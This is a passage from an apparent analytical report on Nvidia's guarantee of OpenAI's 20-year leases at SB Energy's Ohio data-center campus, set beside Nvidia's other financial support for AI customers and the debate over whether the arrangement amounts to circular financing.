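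The indemnity mainly protects Nvidia if OpenAI, the tenant, can pay but chooses not to. It offers much less protection if OpenAI runs out of money, which is the risk that worries lenders most.

### What ends the guarantee

Nvidia's obligations on a building end automatically on the first of several events. The visible ones in Nvidia's form of the contract are these:

- The lease reaches its 20th anniversary.
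- OpenAI terminates the lease in a way that the lease allows.
- Nvidia or OpenAI pays the covered loss in full.
- OpenAI provides a bank guarantee, letter of credit or surety bond from an institution with a high enough credit rating.
- The OpenAI tenant or its parent achieves a specified credit rating.
- A replacement tenant, or a company guaranteeing that tenant, achieves a specified rating.

Three further events and the ratings are blacked out. Nvidia's quarterly report refers only to a "satisfactory credit rating" for OpenAI. Investment grade would be a natural threshold, but Nvidia and SB Energy could have agreed on a higher one.

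The rating clause is the clearest sign that the guarantee is meant to lend Nvidia's credit to OpenAI until OpenAI has good enough credit of its own. A better rating for OpenAI doesn't change the value of a building in southern Ohio, so if the contract covered only property values, there would be no reason for it to end when OpenAI's credit improved. State of AI likewise describes the guarantee as a substitute credit rating.

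The guarantee terminates when OpenAI achieves the rating, and no visible term revives it if a rating agency later downgrades OpenAI, which could happen well before the 20-year lease ends. SB Energy's lenders would presumably want protection against this, such as a requirement that OpenAI hold the rating for a minimum period, and the blacked-out text could contain one. If it doesn't, a single upgrade could leave the lenders relying on OpenAI alone for the rest of the lease. An upgrade before 2028 might even end the guarantees before any of them took effect.

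### Whether the guarantee covers buildings or rent

Reports differ on what Nvidia has guaranteed. Dina argues that the guarantee covers the buildings' value rather than what OpenAI owes, and cites a similar description in the Wall Street Journal. State of AI's headline referred to "$105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent". Axios, citing Nvidia's regulatory filing, described "conditional lease and power payment obligations". Nvidia says it is supporting both, with defined portions of the lease and power payments covered "along with a specified residual-value commitment". Rooprai and Bautzer also reported both.

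The contract supports Nvidia's version, though Dina is right about the largest potential payment. If OpenAI stops paying and SB Energy sells the building, the amount Nvidia owes depends on the sale price and the guaranteed value. Nvidia doesn't have to make monthly rent payments to SB Energy into the 2040s, and it would owe nothing for a covered loss if the building sold for enough. State of AI's headline is wrong if readers take it to mean that Nvidia will pay $105 billion of rent as it falls due.

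The guarantee also covers payments under the lease. A monetary default occurs when OpenAI fails to pay "Project Agreement Costs", a separate category in the contract that covers certain sums due under the lease. SB Energy must then put OpenAI's security deposit and any reserve set aside for debt payments toward these costs before it can ask Nvidia for the rest. Nvidia must also pay specified amounts if it chooses to wait, and if it takes over the lease itself, it becomes the tenant and owes the rent. The main payment covers more than buildings, because the guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs.

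The two readings also differ less than they seem to, because a leased building is worth roughly the present value of its future rent. SB Energy's backlog implies about $212 billion of lease payments over 20 years for the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia is guaranteeing. If OpenAI paid that in equal annual amounts, the payments would be worth about $104 billion at the start with an 8% discount rate, or $112 billion at 7%. Both figures are close to the $105 billion cap. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the backlog includes some other business and the contract's real discount rate is secret. Still, it suggests that the cap is large enough to replace most of the value of OpenAI's rent, even though the contract bases the main payment on the value of the buildings.

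## Other ways Nvidia backs its customers' infrastructure

The Ohio guarantee is about 30 times as large as all of Nvidia's earlier guarantees for customers combined. Nvidia also supports customers in other ways. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 July, it holds shares in them, guarantees some of their leases, promises to rent computing capacity that nobody else wants, and signs leases that it hopes to pass on.

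Nvidia could lose money on its promises to rent capacity even if every customer stayed solvent, because it would have to pay whenever demand for computing was weak.

The latest figures, for the quarter to 25 October, come from Nvidia's November results, its first since Huang left. He resigned as chief executive on 11 November, and the board made Kress interim chief, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, quotes James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, who expects Kress to keep financing the industry with "a little more conservatism".

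### Shares in OpenAI and other companies

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent that didn't oblige either company to complete a deal. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use.

That works out at $10 billion of investment per gigawatt. Nvidia's revenue estimate for the Ohio site implies sales of roughly $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia would have put something like 21% to 28% of its sales back into the customer. (This is a rough comparison, because the Ohio estimate is for later chips and the two deals may measure gigawatts differently.)

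Early in 2026, Huang said the $100 billion had never been a commitment. Nvidia then agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a funding round that also included Amazon and SoftBank. The earlier plan tied each installment to the installation of another gigawatt of Nvidia equipment. The new investment has no such condition, though OpenAI still plans to buy a great deal of that equipment.

OpenAI accounts for the largest part of what Nvidia has put into AI developers. Fortune (2026) puts Nvidia's publicized investments in frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, at nearly $50 billion. Nvidia's holdings in all companies were worth about $99 billion at the end of July:

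- $47.7 billion in publicly traded companies, including some warrants and convertible preferred shares
- $47.9 billion in private companies
- $3.3 billion in "infrastructure financiers", companies that fund data centers and equipment

The total had been about $40 billion in January. Over the next six months, Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded gains of $23.7 billion. So about 40% of the increase came from higher valuations, mostly on shares Nvidia still held. These gains made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit for the half-year.

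Nvidia could not have turned most of the $99 billion into cash quickly. Short-term lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set period, covered $36.9 billion of the publicly traded holdings, and private shares have no open market. Nvidia was free to sell at most about $11 billion on a stock exchange.

Nvidia kept buying shares after July. It spent $58.1 billion on them in the nine months to 25 October, according to Osmonbekov, up from $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier. Subtracting the earlier quarters' purchases leaves $15.7 billion for the latest quarter. Gains slowed to $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings. If Nvidia sold nothing in the quarter, its holdings would have reached about $116 billion by late October, and any sales would make the figure lower.

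By July Nvidia had committed to buy another $25 billion of shares, including $18 billion by the end of January 2027. Some of the October quarter's purchases probably fulfilled those commitments. The commitments are conditional, so Nvidia may not spend all of the money.

When Nvidia buys shares, it can lose only what it paid, and it can gain much more. The Ohio guarantee's only upside for Nvidia is the chip sales it helps to secure.

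### Guarantees of AI clouds' leases

AI clouds typically rent their buildings. Their landlords, like SB Energy's lenders, worry that the tenant may fail before the lease ends. Nvidia guarantees the lease on the land, power and building shell for some AI clouds.

At the end of July, the most Nvidia could owe under these guarantees was $3.5 billion. That maximum falls as the AI clouds pay their landlords over five to seven years. The AI clouds have also placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party holds it in case of a default. This would cover about a fifth of the maximum loss, leaving Nvidia exposed to about $2.8 billion.

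OpenAI got easier terms in Ohio, at least according to the public documents. Nvidia is guaranteeing 20-year leases there, and the documents show no escrow that Nvidia could draw on. The same proportion of escrow on $105 billion would be about $21 billion, which OpenAI couldn't spend on computers. OpenAI does have to give SB Energy a security deposit, but its size isn't public.

Nvidia accounts for the AI cloud guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else pays a debt. It judged their fair value to be "not significant". Fair value reflects the probability of a default, so a guarantee with a very low fair value can still produce a large loss.

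These guarantees appear to have grown quickly since the summer. According to Osmonbekov, Kress said on the November earnings call that Nvidia's credit guarantees totaled $118 billion, including $105 billion for Ohio. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, nearly four times the July figure. The increase of about $9.5 billion could come from one large lease or many small ones, and Nvidia may not have obtained the same escrow terms on the new guarantees. Kress told analysts that Nvidia looks closely at a customer's finances and plans before it helps pay for a data center.

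### Promises to rent unsold capacity

In September 2025, the AI cloud company CoreWeave disclosed an agreement that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. The agreement runs until April 2032 and had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia is also CoreWeave's supplier and one of its shareholders.

Nvidia has since made similar agreements with other AI clouds, although it doesn't name them in its quarterly report. They work roughly like this:

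1. The AI cloud buys Nvidia equipment for a data center.
2. Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from the AI cloud.
3. If another customer offers a better price, the AI cloud can take the capacity away from Nvidia and sell it to that customer. Nvidia's commitment shrinks accordingly.
4. If no other customer wants the capacity, Nvidia pays for it and can use it for its own research.
5. If the AI cloud's sales to others meet certain criteria, Nvidia receives a share of that revenue.

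Suppose Nvidia has agreed to rent capacity for $1 billion a year (an invented figure). If other customers take 70% of it, Nvidia pays $300 million and can use the remaining 30%. If they take all of it, Nvidia pays nothing and may collect some revenue. If they take none, it pays the full $1 billion.

Nvidia has in effect given the AI cloud a put option, the right to sell something at an agreed price if nobody offers more. The AI cloud can therefore show lenders a minimum level of revenue before it has any customers. The option could be worth more to a new AI cloud than a lease guarantee, because it brings in money while the company is still solvent and may prevent a default.

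When Nvidia pays for unsold capacity under these agreements, it can use that capacity itself. It had separately committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity for its own open AI models and vehicle software, and the unsold capacity could replace some of that spending. But Nvidia's researchers need only so much computing, and in a slump Nvidia might have to pay several AI clouds at once for capacity it could rent elsewhere for much less.

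The commitments came to $36 billion in July. Almost none of this was due in the rest of the fiscal year, while $6 billion to $8 billion was due each year from fiscal 2028 to 2031 and the remaining $9 billion later. By October the total had fallen to $32 billion, according to Osmonbekov. Hardly any payments were due yet, so the total probably fell because other customers took some of the capacity, as intended. Canceled or renegotiated agreements would also lower the figure, and new agreements may have hidden part of the decline.

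### Leases that Nvidia signs for others

Nvidia has also signed leases on data centers that it doesn't intend to occupy. The leases total $20 billion over terms of about 15 years, and should begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029 if construction finishes on time. Nvidia expects to reassign them to third parties, which it doesn't name. It lists another $25 billion of leases that haven't started, but those are mainly for designing and testing its own products.

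When sites with power are scarce, signing the lease first lets Nvidia reserve a building before it knows which customer will use it, and lets the developer show lenders a very creditworthy tenant. Nvidia presumably expects whoever takes over the lease to install its chips, although it doesn't mention an exclusivity term like the one in Ohio in its quarterly report.

The sum works out to about $1.3 billion a year. At the rent implied by SB Energy's backlog, about $2.5 billion a year per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly half a gigawatt of capacity. This is only a rough comparison, because the leases may include different services.

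Nvidia takes on more risk per dollar as the tenant here than it does as a guarantor, because it owes the rent from the start unless someone else takes the lease, while a guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults. About $17 billion of the $20 billion falls due after fiscal 2031, so if Nvidia couldn't find a replacement tenant, it would face large payments for a long time.

Finding a new tenant may not end Nvidia's risk either. Under US lease law, a tenant that assigns its lease usually remains liable if the new tenant stops paying, unless the landlord agrees to release the original tenant. If these landlords don't release Nvidia, it will be in much the same position as a guarantor for each lease it reassigns.

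### Longer payment terms and outside investors

Nvidia has also given some customers building large data centers between 90 days and a year to pay, whereas customers normally pay shortly after delivery. It says this arrangement is for investment-grade customers, so OpenAI wouldn't qualify on its own credit.

Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of its revenue comes from sales on these terms. Its unpaid customer bills rose from $40.7 billion in April to $63.1 billion in July, much faster than its sales. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies, calculates that customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. At July's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion in unpaid bills. He attributes the change to the longer terms, although shipping more products near the end of the quarter would have a similar effect.

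On 10 August, Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms that are supposed to shift more of this burden to other investors. The firms, Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, hope to raise $500 billion or more for AI labs, businesses and AI clouds that need Nvidia equipment.

In a typical arrangement of this kind, a fund raises money from investors such as insurers, buys the equipment and leases it to the company that will use it. The fund pays Nvidia when it buys the chips, then recovers its money from the lease payments. If the user defaults, the fund has to find another user or sell used chips. The joint announcement, which Brookfield published, describes the financial firms as able to "independently underwrite" the infrastructure, meaning they would judge the risks themselves and not depend on Nvidia's opinion of its customers.

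Nvidia could guarantee the equipment's residual value, as it does for the Ohio buildings. That would make it easier to raise money from investors but would return some of the risk to Nvidia. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, partly because Nvidia keeps releasing better chips, so the risk would differ from the one in Ohio.

The six partnerships still required final agreements when the companies announced them. Nvidia's earlier plans give reason for caution about the size of the new ones. Its $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI became a $30 billion investment, and press reports of a $250 billion guarantee preceded the $105 billion deal in Ohio. If the firms raise the full $500 billion, the money will come from their investors, apart from anything Nvidia contributes or guarantees.

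### The sums measure different things

The table gives the latest available figure for each kind of support. The totals for guarantees and AI cloud agreements come from Nvidia's results for the October quarter, while the figures for shares and leases are from July.

| Type of support | Sum | Date (2026) | What the sum measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares already held | about $99 billion | July | Market or estimated value of what Nvidia owns |
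| Further share purchases | $25 billion | July | Cash that Nvidia will pay if conditions are met |
| Ohio guarantee | up to $105 billion | October | Most that Nvidia could owe if OpenAI defaults |
| Other guarantees | about $13 billion | October | Most that Nvidia could owe if other customers default |
| AI cloud agreements | $32 billion | October | Rent that Nvidia owes if nobody else takes the capacity |
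| Leases for third parties | $20 billion | July | Rent that Nvidia owes unless someone takes over the leases |
| Outside financing | more than $500 billion | August | Other investors' money, under preliminary agreements |

The column's total of almost $800 billion has no useful meaning. Nvidia has already spent much of the money in the first row, may never pay anything under the guarantees, and doesn't expect to provide most of the money in the last row. The rows can also overlap. If Nvidia remained liable for a lease after reassigning it, the building could move from the lease row to the guarantee row, and residual value support for the outside investors would create new guarantees.

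Published totals of Nvidia's commitments and investments are hard to compare because they include different items. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) reports $540 billion of commitments to suppliers and customers. That figure matches the sum of $390 billion of commitments to suppliers, $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of AI cloud agreements. Most of it is therefore what Nvidia expects to pay for parts and manufacturing, which it will need if its sales grow as planned. In August, Tunguz combined a different set of items, including Nvidia's shares in other companies, into a "$581b stack". The gap between the two totals is therefore weak evidence of how Nvidia's support for customers changed between August and November.

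The largest guarantee may not be the most likely to cost Nvidia money. Nvidia can't owe the main payment on an Ohio building until it is ready for service, in 2028 at the earliest. An AI cloud could run short of customers well before then.

### What AMD, Google and Broadcom offer

Other chip suppliers also support their customers, but on different terms. In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and the last shares also require AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt.

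For OpenAI, the warrants work much like a discount on the chips, similar to the SB Energy warrants it received for signing leases in Texas. OpenAI earns the shares only if it installs the chips. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces their portion of the company.

So the AMD deal costs the most when everything goes well, with OpenAI installing all 6 gigawatts and AMD's share price rising. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio costs nothing in that situation and could cost up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails. AMD's arrangement is safer for the supplier in a downturn, but it doesn't help OpenAI much with landlords, who want someone to promise the rent. (Nvidia has received warrants as well. In the quarter to July it obtained some from publicly traded companies that it didn't name, and valued them at $824 million.)

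Google's lease guarantees are more like the Ohio deal. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and in 2025 it agreed to back data center leases that the AI cloud company Fluidstack had signed with two bitcoin mining companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining. It promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to TeraWulf and up to $1.4 billion of those to Cipher. In return, the landlords gave Google warrants for shares amounting to about 14% of TeraWulf and 5.4% of Cipher.

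Google received shares in the landlords in exchange for its guarantees, whereas Nvidia is paying for its shares in SB Energy, with a 10% discount on half of them. Nvidia's main compensation in Ohio is the exclusive right to supply the site's chips. Google may also find it easier to handle a default, because it runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and could use an empty data center itself. Nvidia would more likely need to find another tenant.

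Broadcom, which designs custom chips with companies such as Google, has guaranteed debt for the chips themselves. It guaranteed about $30.6 billion of the $35 billion that Anthropic arranged in 2026, far more than Google has promised to the two mining companies' landlord businesses. The chips will probably lose value faster than the Ohio buildings, but Nvidia's guarantee lasts up to 20 years, far longer than chip loans usually run.

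## The view that the deal is supply planning

Nvidia's own case for the Ohio deal treats a building with power as one more component to secure in advance, like memory. Huang published the argument on LinkedIn on the day of the signing, State of AI reported. He and Kress returned to it nine days later, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). It runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can use AI chips without a site, and sites with power are scarce.
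2. Large cloud companies can secure sites themselves, but AI labs are growing faster than their credit.
3. Nvidia already commits money to scarce inputs in advance when it can see demand for its products.
4. OpenAI pays the rent, so Nvidia's money doesn't fund OpenAI's purchases.
5. The site will outlast several generations of chips, and another customer can take it over if OpenAI leaves.

### Sites as a scarce component

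Huang told analysts that companies can no longer just buy the technology and set it up. They first have to secure the land, power and building shell, often two or three years ahead. Nvidia therefore works with developers and power companies as well as its own suppliers. Huang said people once asked why a chip company was working with memory makers, and that they now understood.

In August Kress forecast that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75% to 71% or 72% by the quarter ending in January, mainly because a shortage had made memory so expensive. Nvidia buys far ahead to limit such problems. It had committed $279 billion to supply and capacity by late July, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, and its commitments to suppliers were about $390 billion in October. The $105 billion guarantee cap is a little over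 a quarter of the October figure.

Some outside analysts also see this planning as one of Nvidia's main strengths. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that the systems, software and supply chain around Nvidia's chips protect it from rivals more than the chips do. Kress said in November that the supply agreements now extend to the end of the decade.

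There is less evidence that sites are as scarce as memory. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, including power, buildings, memory and chip manufacturing, he replied that the entire supply chain was struggling to keep up and didn't single out sites.

Nvidia's sales forecasts are better evidence of demand for chips than of a shortage of buildings. In August it expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028. Customers' forecasts implied growth of 100%, and Nvidia blamed the gap on supply. Fortune (2026) called the August results the toughest rebuttal yet to people who think AI is a bubble. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress raised the forecast to 75% in November.

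But fiscal 2028 ends just before the first Ohio building is due to open. As long as Nvidia can't make enough chips for the sites its customers already have, another site won't add much to its sales. The argument therefore depends on the shortage of sites becoming a tighter limit on Nvidia's sales than chip supply between 2028 and 2030. That is plausible, given how many power plants and transmission lines the Ohio campus alone still needs.

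### Why AI labs need a guarantor

Nvidia argues that cloud providers and investment-grade companies can secure their own sites, but that the leading AI labs can't yet, despite their fast-growing revenue. It believes a shortage of computing is holding the labs back, and that more computing would bring them better products, more users and more revenue, which would help pay the rent.

Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, likewise described Nvidia as essentially lending OpenAI its own credit rating. She earlier compared Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic to parents cosigning the lease on a first apartment. The comparison also fits Nvidia's guarantee, since parents who cosign usually expect their child to pay the rent.

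The technology writer Parekh, in *AI*, also focused on what the guarantee makes possible. It lets creditors lend against leases to an unprofitable company, which then installs the computers that customers pay to use. "Bookings become buildings become billings," he wrote. Parekh accepts the word "circular" and calls Nvidia something like a lender of last resort, but he thinks the arrangement is a path to real revenue.

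Nvidia says it will support only exceptional sites with visible, lasting demand, and that most of its customers will go on finding their own. But it hasn't set a public limit on this support, and Kress expected the labs that need Nvidia's balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business next year. On Nvidia's latest forecasts, revenue in fiscal 2028 would be roughly $740 billion, so a quarter would be about $185 billion, slightly more than its entire revenue in the six months to July 2026.

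Kress also told analysts that Nvidia would provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing at another AI lab, which she didn't name. At the Ohio guarantee's rate per gigawatt, that would take a guarantee of almost $50 billion, but all of Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio totaled about $13 billion in October. Either Nvidia had not yet signed most of this support, or the support is much smaller per gigawatt than the Ohio guarantee.

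### Why Nvidia says the financing isn't circular

In its post of 17 August, Nvidia asks "Is this circular financing?" and answers "No", arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease. This accurately describes the guarantee. As long as OpenAI pays its rent, none of the $105 billion goes toward buying Nvidia's products, and if OpenAI defaults, the money goes to SB Energy.

The $1.5 billion from the share purchase also goes to SB Energy, which doesn't buy the chips. By contrast, Nvidia's abandoned plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI would have given cash to the chip buyer.

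The supply planning view explains OpenAI's finances less fully. OpenAI expects to pay for the capacity partly with money from investors, and critics point out that Nvidia is one of them.

Kress defended the support as a good investment, whereas Huang's argument is that the money doesn't go around in a circle. She acknowledged on the August call that "some will call this circular financing" and said that Nvidia sees it differently. She described the labs as "once-in-a-generation companies" with proven technology and soaring use, and said she expected excellent returns. She also said Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use the equipment. All of this could be true even if the financing were circular.

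Huang also told CNBC on 10 August that the money for the $500 billion financing partnerships was all third-party capital, according to Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA) CEO says deals will support broad build out of AI*. Larry Fink, chief executive of BlackRock, which has a commercial interest in the partnerships, said in the same interview that "we need to raise this money as fast as possible", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026). Their remarks don't apply to the Ohio deal, in which Nvidia is putting its own credit at risk.

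### A site for several generations of chips

Nvidia releases new AI hardware about once a year, with Vera Rubin Ultra planned for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. A lease that starts in 2028 could run through many releases. OpenAI won't replace its equipment every year, but each time it does, Nvidia can sell it another full set without anyone finding a new site. 李 accepts this logic in *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户*, interpreting the deal as Nvidia's attempt to turn a one-time job of building a data center and filling it with GPUs into a long-lived asset that it can keep supplying.

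Nvidia says that if OpenAI stopped using the site, cloud companies, other businesses, AI labs or start-ups could take the capacity. It bases this on CUDA, its software platform for programming GPUs. Many developers already write for CUDA, so a new tenant could probably run its existing programs on the Ohio equipment. A building full of chips made for a single company's models would be harder to pass on. Nvidia's post gives no figures to show whether a new tenant would pay enough rent.

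The exclusivity term fits this view well. Just as paying for memory in advance gets Nvidia memory, guaranteeing a building gets it a place that only its equipment can fill, apart from the limited exceptions. Without that term, Nvidia could end up guaranteeing a building for a rival's chips or OpenAI's own.

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, raised the last possibility on the August call when he asked how Nvidia could invest so much in OpenAI and Anthropic while both were designing their own chips. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models, for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's equipment handles every stage of AI work and is available in every cloud. He said he was fully confident that both companies would remain customers for a long time. If he is right, Nvidia gives up little by insisting on exclusivity, but also needs it less.

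### How Nvidia's projections fit together

Nvidia's revenue figures for Ohio are a seller's projections, but they are consistent with one another. Nvidia estimates revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion for each set of about 1.5 million GPUs. On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt at about $18 billion for its Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. At the Vera Rubin rate, 4.25 gigawatts would bring in $170 billion, near the middle of the estimated range. Huang expects later generations to bring in more per gigawatt.

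Nvidia's larger projection is roughly $600 billion through 2030 for all of OpenAI's sites. It is not entirely clear from Nvidia's wording whether this covers OpenAI's 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments or the 16 that would include the option capacity. Sixteen is more likely because it gives $37.5 billion per gigawatt, slightly below the Vera Rubin figure, which makes sense if OpenAI also uses some older equipment. Twelve would give $50 billion per gigawatt, well above that figure.

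| Part of the projection | Gigawatts | Revenue at $37.5 billion per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio, initial capacity | 4.25 | about $160 billion |
| OpenAI's other commitments | about 7.75 | about $290 billion |
| Ohio, option capacity | 3.75 | about $140 billion |
| Total | about 16 | about $590 billion |

Nearly half of the $600 billion comes from commitments outside Ohio, so the figure doesn't measure what the guarantee would bring in. The 2030 date is also optimistic, because construction of the campus is due to continue until 2032. The projection includes the option capacity, which Nvidia hasn't agreed to back, and would fall to about $450 billion if none of that capacity were ready for equipment by 2030. Even the lower figure includes purchases that OpenAI has planned but may not be bound to make.

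### Where the comparison with memory is weakest

If Nvidia buys memory for OpenAI's systems and OpenAI fails, Nvidia can use the memory in systems for Amazon or Microsoft. The Ohio guarantee has secured Nvidia a site, but unlike the memory purchase, it becomes expensive if OpenAI fails and doesn't pay for the site.

The commitments also last for different lengths of time. Kress said that the largest part of Nvidia's supply commitments falls in the first three years, while each Ohio guarantee can last for 20 years after a building opens. Nvidia says it secures inputs when it has "visibility into customer demand", but Huang told analysts that its forecast for fiscal 2028 was the first it had ever given a full year in advance. The OpenAI commitments that Nvidia cites run through 2030, when the last of the guaranteed buildings will be opening. Nvidia can therefore see demand for the first set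 of equipment much better than for later sets.

The best answer to this is that components are riskier, and the guarantee safer, than the comparison suggests. Nvidia can't use every part in every product. In early 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders of the H20, a chip it had designed for China before the US government restricted exports (Nvidia, 2026). A building with a power connection should stay useful for longer than a particular chip. Nvidia also has to pay for the components it orders, but it may never pay anything under the guarantee, and its exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent.

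The timing of the sales also helps Nvidia. OpenAI would normally install its first set of equipment soon after a building opened, so if it defaulted later, Nvidia would probably already have been paid for that equipment. At the 72% to 73% gross margin Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028, one generation of equipment in the initial capacity would earn it roughly $110 billion to $145 billion before operating costs and tax, more than the guarantee cap.

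This calculation relies on Nvidia's own revenue projection and assumes that Nvidia couldn't have sold the same chips elsewhere. It also assumes that Nvidia sells the equipment rather than renting it to OpenAI.

Even if the defenders are right that the deal is supply planning, a data center is harder than a component to redirect to another customer. Nvidia can ship spare memory to a customer anywhere, but a replacement tenant would have to want a very large data center in southern Ohio and pay most of the rent OpenAI had agreed to.

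## The view that the deal is circular financing

Critics and defenders of the Ohio deal agree on the basic facts: OpenAI's credit was too weak for the buildings' lenders, so its chip supplier added its own. Critics call this "circular", a word that covers three separate claims:

- Nvidia's credit makes some of its own sales possible, so its revenue overstates what customers would buy without its help.
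- The companies own shares in one another, so a failure at one would damage the others.
- A guarantee is harder for investors to see than a loan, so they may underestimate the risk.

Michael Burry, the best-known critic, was criticizing July's $250 billion plan. The day after the smaller deal was signed, Hong wrote that it still raised concerns about artificial demand for chips. Hong sees the Ohio site as a test of whether AI companies can earn enough from outside customers to justify spending that the industry itself finances.

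Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that investors were right to worry about a "never-ending loop of AI deals". But she thought some circular financing was inevitable with so few companies in the business, and that the biggest test was whether the investments earned decent returns.

### The Federal Reserve's description

The US Federal Reserve described circular financing in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. According to a Chinese summary, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Fed wrote that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of GPUs used as collateral, which helps AI companies buy them. GPU makers and large cloud companies also often buy shares in the smaller companies, and the Fed calls the resulting pattern "circular financing". The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *聯儲局調查* that the Fed also discussed long-term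 contracts, leases and guarantees that help smaller project operators raise money.

The Ohio deal fits most of this description:

- **A strong company supports a weaker borrower.** Nvidia supports SB Energy, whose largest project financing so far was an issue of junk-rated notes.
- **The support is a residual value guarantee.** Nvidia has given one, but it covers buildings and power, whereas the Fed's example covers GPUs. The Fed's wider discussion of leases and guarantees fits Ohio better.
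- **The borrower buys the guarantor's chips.** This fits only in part. SB Energy borrows for the buildings, and OpenAI has to obtain the chips. The exclusivity term connects the two.
- **The guarantor also buys shares.** Nvidia has invested in both SB Energy and OpenAI.

The Fed's assessment is more balanced than the critics'. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the Fed as writing that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn". 信報 takes this to mean that the arrangements could limit the damage to the wider financial system. But the Fed warned that these firms' exposure "may be substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities". Both points apply to Nvidia in Ohio, where it has agreed to take losses that SB Energy's lenders would otherwise bear.

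### Where the money goes

| Payment | Sum | Does it come back to Nvidia as sales? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | $30 billion | Yes, to the extent that OpenAI spends it on Nvidia equipment |
| Nvidia buys SB Energy shares | $3 billion, half of it already paid | No, because SB Energy doesn't buy the chips |
| OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy | about $10.6 billion a year once the initial capacity is open | No, it goes to SB Energy's costs, lenders and shareholders |
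| OpenAI or a financing company buys Nvidia equipment | $150 billion to $200 billion per generation, on Nvidia's estimate | This is the sale itself |
| Nvidia pays under the guarantee | nothing unless OpenAI defaults, then up to $105 billion | No, it goes to SB Energy |

The rent figure comes from SB Energy's backlog and is approximate.

Only Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI directly gives OpenAI cash that it can spend on Nvidia's chips, and that investment isn't part of the Ohio contracts. If OpenAI spent all of it on equipment for the initial capacity, the money would pay for 15% to 20% of the first generation of equipment. But OpenAI will probably have spent much of it elsewhere before the first building opens in 2028.

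Small amounts of the $3 billion for SB Energy could come back to Nvidia. SB Energy has agreed to buy OpenAI's software, and OpenAI could spend that income on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia will also own a small part of SB Energy, so it will have a claim on some of the profit from OpenAI's rent. That profit would be a return on an investment and wouldn't add to Nvidia's chip sales.

Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow to construct the buildings, and the exclusivity term reserves them for Nvidia equipment. This can all happen without Nvidia paying anything under the guarantee. The deal is therefore circular if circular financing includes a supplier's credit as well as its cash, as it does in the Fed's description.

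### The reply that OpenAI pays the lease

Nvidia says the financing is not circular, since OpenAI will pay the lease. This is a good answer to the simplest form of the charge, that Nvidia is buying its own chips with its own cash. The projected cost of the data center also supports it. Hong reports that Nvidia's investor materials give a total cost for AI infrastructure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the initial capacity would cost roughly $213 billion to $255 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI would cover only 12% to 14% of that, so most of the money has to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors and lenders.

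But OpenAI's rent money isn't wholly independent of Nvidia, whose $30 billion investment equals almost three years of rent on the initial capacity. Nobody can say which of OpenAI's dollars will pay the rent, so neither side can prove much by tracing the money.

The reply also doesn't address the lenders' decision whether to finance the buildings, which comes years before any rent is due. If OpenAI's promise to pay had been enough for the lenders, the guarantee would have been worth little to SB Energy.

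Carmakers face a milder version of this issue when they guarantee their customers' loans. The sales are real and the buyers make the payments, but some couldn't have bought a car without the guarantee. Sales during a period of generous credit are therefore a less reliable guide to demand than cash sales.

### Does Nvidia's revenue overstate demand?

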